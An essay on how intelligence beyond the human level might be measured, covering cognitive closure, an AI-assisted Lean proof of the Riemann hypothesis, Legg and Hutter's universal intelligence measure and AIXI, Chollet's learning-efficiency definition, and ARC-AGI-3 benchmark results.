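Some philosophers and linguists think parts of reality are permanently beyond human understanding. Colin McGinn gave this idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. McGinn thinks humans are closed to the theory that explains how brains produce consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about our neurons by studying the brain, but he argues that neither method can lead us to whatever connects them. He believes the connection is entirely natural, which directly answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism.

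The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but it cannot learn one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that inborn structure both enables and limits a mind. The structure that lets children learn a human language from little evidence would also make a language built on very different principles hard or impossible to learn in the same way. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that any mind with a built-in structure will probably be unable to think some thoughts.

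In a 2017 reply, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish being unable to represent a theory from being unable to grasp it intuitively. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional spacetime or Bostrom's 200-dimensional hypersphere, but physicists can write down the equations for spacetime, test them and use them. Writing, mathematics, instruments and collaboration have extended what people can represent. A rat has none of these, so its failure in the prime-number maze is weak evidence about human limits.

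This reply rebuts the simple argument that evolved brains must be unable to grasp some theories because other animals' brains are, but it does not show that tools can extend human understanding indefinitely. Finding a theory may also depend on a good intuitive feel for the subject, so a machine with intuitions about 200 dimensions might discover things that people could only check afterwards.

Neither side can easily test its view, because nobody can give an example of a thought that humans cannot have. As one commenter on the forum post observes, the most we can do is notice that we are confused. A partial test is for people to try to understand the results that machines now produce, which people can verify but did not find themselves.

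### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day and left mathematicians to explain the proof's ideas.

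Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. A person who read one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need almost 23 years to read it. Alpöge also had the proof written out in ordinary mathematical prose, but that version came to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to post it.

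But length is a poor measure of difficulty. The first theorem in Alpöge's long version began with the statement that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the long one. At ten seconds a line, it would take just over five weeks to read. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, so making the proof easier to follow made it about four times as long.

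People can already follow the outline of the proof, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three steps. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one vertical line. The proof first shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a ceiling throughout some very long ranges. It then shows that a zero to the right of the line would contradict this. Finally, a symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left.

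People have yet to fully explain the first step, which is the hard one. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), from early December, gives a short derivation that also leaves the crucial bound unproved. The Lean proof does not have these gaps.

Alpöge understands part of the proof well. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude toward the right version for the full problem. But he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he presented the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In some places, he paraphrased a summary by Claude that he warned might make no sense.

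Understanding this result can mean several things. Knowing what the proof establishes requires understanding the statement of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that computers can check the proof, but a person still has to read the twenty or so lines that state the theorem and judge whether they match what mathematicians mean by it. After that, a person only has to trust the checking programs to know that the theorem is true, but knowing why it is true requires understanding the ideas behind the hard step. A mathematician who really understood those ideas could use them on other problems.

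A simplified explanation can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of another AI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, did not correspond to the written one. People who read only the written proof might therefore think they understood why the theorem was true when they had followed a different and possibly faulty argument.

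The Riemann proof is not good evidence for cognitive closure. Two weeks is a short time to digest a major proof, and Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that to take years. Large proofs by humans can also be hard to grasp. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

A full explanation would also not be strong evidence that humans can understand everything. People had posed the question, and Torres also reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A proof built largely from human concepts should be easier for humans to understand than one that requires entirely new concepts. Sernau's team shortened the proof quickly, which supports Vlerick and Boudry's view that tools extend human understanding.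 But the tool was Claude, so people may increasingly depend on machines to explain what machines have found.

Mathematicians also disagree about how much this would matter. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards human understanding as the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. If so, a proof that nobody understands leaves most of the work undone. Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to take mathematics so far that nobody could learn enough in a lifetime to reach the frontier, even in a very narrow field. Humans might be able to understand every idea along the way, but nobody would live long enough to reach the last one. Better explanations would shorten the time needed to learn, but they might not keep up with AI's progress.

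### How much speed and memory could amount to

Even if Deutsch is right that machines can surpass people only in speed and memory, the difference could be enormous. A mind that thought like a human but a million times faster would do 80 years of thinking in about 42 minutes. Aaronson doubts that AIs could be incomprehensible in principle, but he came to think it plausible that humanity will eventually have to deal with intelligences greater than its own.

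Speed helps less when thinking is only part of the work. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and the rest is spent waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks *s* times faster finishes the project 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. When thinking takes up 90% of the time, even thinking a million times faster makes the project only about ten times faster. In pure mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking, the gain could be close to the full million.

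Besides saving time on looking things up, more memory can help a mind make discoveries, many of which come from connecting two known facts. Since *n* facts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a mind that knew 10,000 times as many facts as a person would have about 100 million times as many pairs to search for connections. It would still need good judgment to choose among them. A person could keep the same facts on paper, but would have to know which two pages to compare.

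Deutsch replied that people could use the same technology to improve themselves, so the gap need not last. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Until someone does, machines could greatly outperform people in virtually every field, which would be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Deutsch's argument rules out only a quality superintelligence whose ideas humans could not understand however much time and help they had.

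Speed and memory both have ratio scales, but his view would not make superintelligence easier to measure. Even if a machine's only advantage were reaching the same answers sooner, no single number would describe how far ahead it was, because a mind can also save time by using better methods, and the saving depends on the problem. Counting each operation as one step, the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to *n* is three times as fast as adding them one by one when *n* is 10, and about 333,000 times as fast when *n* is a million.

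## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

Any overall score for a machine depends on how much weight each problem gets. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a way to set these weights without referring to people. They consider IQ a poor model for machines because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every new technology.

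They start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn each part of it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is how well the agent does in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is how complex that environment is. The agent's score is therefore a weighted sum of its results, in which simpler environments count for more.

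### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, just as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

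Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" wins 50 cents a round on average. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 90% of the time. A player who notices this and switches to "two" averages 81 cents a round, while one who keeps guessing "one" averages 18 cents. The reward therefore depends partly on how well the player learns.

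Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time limit, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, and *V* is the agent's expected total.

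### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. A test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, and the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5.

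Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits could produce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

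Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight, which is why the formula contains 2^(−*K*). This weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

An environment's complexity differs from its difficulty. An environment with an enormously complicated structure could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, while a very short program can define an extremely hard problem.

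### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, and that two agents achieve these results in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Third | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.0078, or about 0.276. Agent B scores about 0.188. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a higher unweighted average.

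The weights also mean that A has little reason to improve where it is weakest. If it went from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 in the third environment, its score would rise by only 0.007. It could gain as much by going from 0.9 to 0.93 in the first.

Realistic problems are far more complex than seven bits. If the shortest program for the game of chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10^−301, and a perfect player would outscore a beginner by no more than that. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, because the simple program can learn a little in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

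This seems right for a measure of general ability, but it means that universal intelligence can compress differences at the top, much as human-based scales do. Two agents that had both mastered the simple environments could have almost the same score even if only one could do advanced science. The compression is milder for an agent that gets better at complex environments in general, because there are so many of them that their tiny weights can add up to a substantial one.

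### AIXI and the top of the scale

Legg and Hutter check that their formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. One that records which actions earned rewards does better, a version that also remembers the previous round does better still, and an agent that plans two rounds ahead ranks above both. The planning agent can succeed in an environment modeled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little and climbing earns nothing until the agent slides back down. Climbing and sliding earns over five times as much as resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

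The best possible agent in this series is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and starts with the weights in the formula. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis. For example, an environment of complexity 2 starts with 32 times the weight of one of complexity 7. If an observation had a probability of 1% in the simple environment and 90% in the complex one, the complex one becomes almost three times as likely as the simple one. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

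AIXI has the highest average score, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note, so after twelve rounds an intelligent player will keep saying it. If the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round, a player who never noticed the pattern may survive by luck.

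No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest for some output, we would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Even if we knew every complexity, the planning would take far too much computation. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in score.

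The scale therefore has a top that does not depend on people. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that on a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, every agent scores above 0 and below 1. Some environments always give the maximum reward and others always give none, so no agent can succeed everywhere or fail everywhere.

They also prove that computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as we like, even though none can reach it. An agent could use a table of what AIXI would do in its first *k* rounds. If each round's reward counts for 95% as much as the previous one's, everything after round 100 makes up about 0.6% of the total, so an agent that copied AIXI for 100 rounds and then did nothing useful would score within 0.006 of it. But if each round had four possible combinations of observation and reward, the table would need more than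 10⁶⁰ entries, so an agent that scores almost as well as AIXI can still be impossible to build.

Even with a fixed top and bottom, universal intelligence is at best an interval scale, because the range of rewards is a convention. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 become 20 and 60 if rewards run from −100 to 100 instead, so we cannot use the measure to say that one agent is "twice as intelligent" as another.

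### Estimating the score

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generate random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and use each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so the results don't need to be weighted separately. The test discards programs that run for too long. A random bit decides whether to reverse all of a program's rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

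In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent came last. Above it, in ascending order, were an agent that tracked the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly.

The sample also shows that complex environments can matter collectively. Just over 60% of the programs had more than ten symbols, and Legg and Veness found many environments incomprehensible once programs reached about 30 symbols. These figures are only a rough guide to the theoretical weights, because they describe programs in one language and a long program may produce a simple environment.

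### How far the reference machine decides the result

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that can simulate any other. Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of any output by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference hardly matters for very long outputs.

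The choice of reference machine matters much more here, because complexity is an exponent in the formula. Suppose another reference machine gives the first environment in the example a complexity of 7 and the third a complexity of 2. Agent A now scores about 0.082 and B about 0.285, which reverses their order. A shift of five bits changed each of those weights by a factor of 32. *Artificiality's First Exam*, a 2026 paper on testing AI beyond the human level, points out that the fixed number of bits is as large as an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run another's code. With an interpreter of 100 bits, the weights could change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

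Leike and Hutter show how drastically the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They take the first action AIXI chooses under one reference machine and construct an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A second reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, the original AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

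They also prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a chosen machine. The criticism is unlikely to reflect hostility, since Hutter helped to invent both the measure and AIXI.

One reply is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness add that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could first train on sample environments, because it would learn which ones were common. Their rankings held up when they changed the number of symbols, the layout of the tape and the limit on computing time. This is encouraging, but they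 tested only variations on a single machine.

The reply would be stronger if somebody could say which machine is natural. Markus Müller tried to find one by averaging over how easily machines simulate each other, but Leike and Hutter report that this failed because the average does not converge. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translations to and from a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

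Genewein and colleagues say that researchers often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, though they accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training a general predictor on it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead treats the environment that contains the agent as the reference machine. Both choices are reasonable, but they tie the scale to particular data or a particular world, so agents in different worlds could not be compared on one neutral scale.

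### Worlds that nobody lives in

A related objection is that most computable environments have nothing to do with ours. An agent could lose points for failing at abstract games that no person or machine will ever need to play. People expect objects to keep existing when nobody is looking at them, which helps in the real world but would mislead them in many computable environments.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to base intelligence on good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The number-sequence example shows that testers expect simple answers, but not that simple environments are more likely or that success in them matters more.

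In the first of two replies, Genewein and colleagues argue that if a computer could simulate every physical process, the measure already includes every environment that could exist, along with any goal that a computable reward can describe. This answers the charge that the measure leaves out real problems well, but including those problems does not give them much weight.

Their other reply is that testers could limit the environments to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, so they also suggest giving such tasks more weight without excluding the rest. Legg and Veness similarly suggested a reference machine that resembles the real world closely enough for common challenges to come up often. Such a machine would be hard to build, and they used a very simple one instead. Either change would make the score more useful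 to people but would also bring human interests back into a measure designed to avoid them.

### The cost of computation

The formula scores a result the same whether the agent needs a second of computing to achieve it or more energy than the Sun will ever produce. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just for having a smaller brain. They would also give full credit to an agent that worked entirely from a gigantic table of answers. They consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, but not part of what intelligence means.

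The argument is fair as a point about definitions, but it is less helpful for judging how much more intelligent than people a real machine could be, because every real machine has limited computing power. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation, and that predicting even an environment with a short description can take a great deal of computation. For example, a short program could reward an agent for naming the digit of √2 at position 10^(10^100). This environment is simple, so it has a relatively high weight, but no physical computer could calculate the answer. AIXI could, so part of its lead over people comes from problems that no real machine could solve.

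Legg and Hutter suggest one remedy, which is to use a measure of complexity by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps then has a complexity of 60 instead of 20, and its weight falls by a factor of about a trillion. This version is also computable.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which links intelligence to energy use, calls the original measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. Anyone can calculate the result, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about every overall score.

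### Agents that are part of their world

The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons, knowing that nothing in the game can reach them. A real machine runs on hardware that its environment can damage or alter. AIXI also cannot represent itself correctly, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself.

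The simplest fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns the pattern, though a person would see it at once. A technical correction solves the problem for environments without randomness. It is still unknown whether the agent would ever choose those sequences itself.

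They are more optimistic about an older approach, which adds a "reflective oracle" that lets agents reason about other agents like themselves. An algorithm can approximate this kind of agent by revising its answers as it runs, which no one has shown for the original AIXI. But the theory still doesn't limit how much computation the agent uses.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this approach. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and can consistently predict one another. This can change which action is best. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting if the other's choice is held fixed. A standard agent defects, but an agent that knows its copy will make the same choice can cooperate, and both then earn more than if both had defected.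 The best possible agent therefore depends partly on how a theory separates an agent from its world, so even the top of the scale is not completely settled.

### Where humans would rank

Universal intelligence covers everything from random behavior to a theoretical maximum without using people as a reference point. Bostrom and Yudkowsky need such a measure, but nobody has calculated a human score on this one. If human behavior is computable, humans must score below AIXI, but how far below is unknown.

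Legg and Hutter speculate that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses. They add that this is difficult to know without experiments.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, ran a small test. They gave seven puzzles to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. In each puzzle, the player moved between colored squares. Two other characters moved in repeating patterns, one leaving rewards and the other penalties, and the player had to work out which was which. The researchers gave the same puzzles to Q-learning, a simple program that learns how well each action works in each situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant.

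This is weak evidence that people rank low. The puzzles were a simplified set, not a sample of all computable environments, and the researchers had tried 400 settings for the program, Q-learning, to find good ones. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test had failed to show the difference between the program and people. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited an algorithm better. But rejecting a result because people should have done better means judging the test by human intelligence, which a measure independent of humans was supposed to make unnecessary.

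The result of a better experiment would still depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that if a person's behavior is computable, some reference machine gives that person a score within a thousandth of the maximum. Another machine, which penalizes the person's first action, would put the same person near the bottom. The claim that humans rank low therefore needs an estimate of their score and a good argument for the chosen machine, and it currently lacks both.

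Even a reliable score would be hard to interpret. Suppose people scored 0.60, a new machine scored 0.61 and the maximum was 0.90. The machine might have scored higher because it learned simple button-pressing games slightly faster, or because it was far better than people across a huge range of complex environments. Most of the remaining gap might come from problems that no physical machine could solve.

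## Measures based on learning efficiency, optimisation power and task difficulty

Universal intelligence gives full credit to an agent that looks up every answer in a gigantic table, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet would give it almost none. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill is a better sign of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have learned it using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other skills. A chess program may have no such abilities, since its programmers could have worked out its strategy themselves.

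### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. For a single task, his formula is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over the system's possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on tasks people value more. Every quantity in the fraction except skill comes from the lengths of programs, as in universal intelligence.

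Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. If the system starts with 200 bits of relevant information, its priors are 0.2. Its experience is the sum of the relevant new information offered at each training step, divided by the same 1,000 bits. A slow learner has to see the same information several times, and each time adds to its experience.

Generalization difficulty is high when the practice material is a poor guide to the real task. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label numbers as true or false. Its practice examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true, and the simplest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both practice numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, but it is longer. If someone with the simplest practice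 program and the original system still needed 600 more bits to write the 1,000-bit solution, the generalization difficulty would be 0.6.

Suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1, but one needs experience of 0.8 and the other needs 2.8. Their scores are 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 and 0.6/3.0 = 0.2, so the faster learner counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally good at it.

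The example also suggests a limit on learning efficiency. Unless it is lucky, a learner cannot end up with more information about a solution than it started with or gained from experience. If it ends up with the entire 1,000-bit program, its priors and experience must add up to at least 1. A learner that needs exactly 1 has wasted nothing, so no mind could learn that solution from less. A system might find a different solution that needs less information, so this isn't a strict limit on the formula, but it suggests that machines can outdo people at learning only to the extent that people waste what they see. Nobody can calculate how much people waste, because no program can compute the shortest solution to every task.

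*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. This matters for superintelligence because a machine that already knew how to treat every disease would have nothing left to learn about treating them, so it would score poorly on medicine if measured by learning efficiency. Chollet accepts this consequence, but most people would care more about the machine's ability to treat disease.

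### Why Chollet keeps humans as the reference point

Chollet begins his argument with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems, if each is equally likely. A system can therefore learn well only if it makes assumptions that suit some problems and not others.

Human assumptions suit some tasks much better than others. People are close to optimal at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, probably because they evolved to find their way around. When researchers ask for the longest route, people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains, play basketball and swim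 across lakes, none of which human bodies evolved to do, but would die on the surface of Venus.

He concludes that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range researchers can currently study properly. He explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter, writing that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He also wants tests to assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. A test that used words or arrows would favor people who had already learned what they mean.

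The argument shows that somebody has to choose a range of tasks, and Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines support this conclusion. But the argument doesn't show that the range has to be human. Chollet claims only that a human range is all researchers can manage at present, and he sees no reason why human learning efficiency should be an upper bound.

His conditions for a fair comparison still limit what the comparison can show about a superintelligence. Humans and the machine must both be able to learn the tasks and reach the level of skill that counts as success. The comparison therefore doesn't measure a machine's ability to master something no person could learn, or to become far better than the best person. It can only show that the machine reaches the shared level of skill with less information.

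### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine

Chollet's formula is impossible to calculate exactly, so he designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

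The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things.

The Foundation paid members of the public to play each game for the first time. For each level, it used the median number of actions among players who finished as the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². When the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

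An AI can score above 100% on a level where it beats the baseline. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the printed formula squares the limit of 1.15, which gives about 132%. The extra can offset a low score on another level of the same game, but the score for each game, and therefore for the whole test, cannot exceed 100%.

The Foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each one finished it. A typical person would therefore probably not finish them all.

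### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

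The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and it condenses the record of a long game when that record becomes too large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these features had already greatly raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

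Neither setup tells the model the rules of a game. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with humans. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup too.

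It is less clear what held the early models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend mainly on how well a model can perceive shapes in a grid of numbers, and much less on planning. The Foundation disagrees. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-built set of tools, which suggests that the model could see that grid well enough. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the tools.

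High scores no longer require a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard from an open-source model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in this year's competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Competitors design their systems for these particular tests, though, so the scores partly reflect the designers' intelligence.

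### What the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out

GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning level on the adapted setup, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually takes about as many actions as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

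Capping the score at 100% hides most of this lead. On a level where Astra took 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline, the uncapped (*h*/*a*)² would be about 430%. A later model that needed only a quarter of the human actions would get 1,600%, but both would score 100% on the test.

Removing the limit would extend the scale, but scores would still have a maximum because every level has a shortest possible solution. If an ordinary player needs 20 actions and the shortest solution takes 8, no mind can be more than 2.5 times as efficient as that player. The Foundation estimates the shortest solution for each game, so this is a rare case in which researchers can directly measure how far efficiency could rise above the human level. A first-time player must also use some actions to learn the rules, so the real maximum is probably lower.

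The score also doesn't include the money and energy used to play. Running Astra at its highest reasoning level on the adapted setup cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human volunteers cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses, most of which paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Calling Astra simply "more efficient" would be misleading, because it needs less experience of a game than people do but far more money and energy.

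Training is missing too, although Chollet's formula would count any relevant knowledge a model gained from it. The Foundation believes that models had effectively practiced for the earlier ARC tests. In one run, Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colors even though its instructions never mentioned them. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by keeping most of its games private and making them unlike the public ones. But people also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, and nobody has a good way to compare that with a model's training. Astra's results show that it can learn new games from fewer actions than an ordinary person, but not that it has learned more from less experience over its whole existence.

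### Speed of adaptation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, agrees with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill but rejects his human benchmark. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. Programs that play far better are not especially hard to write, so Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

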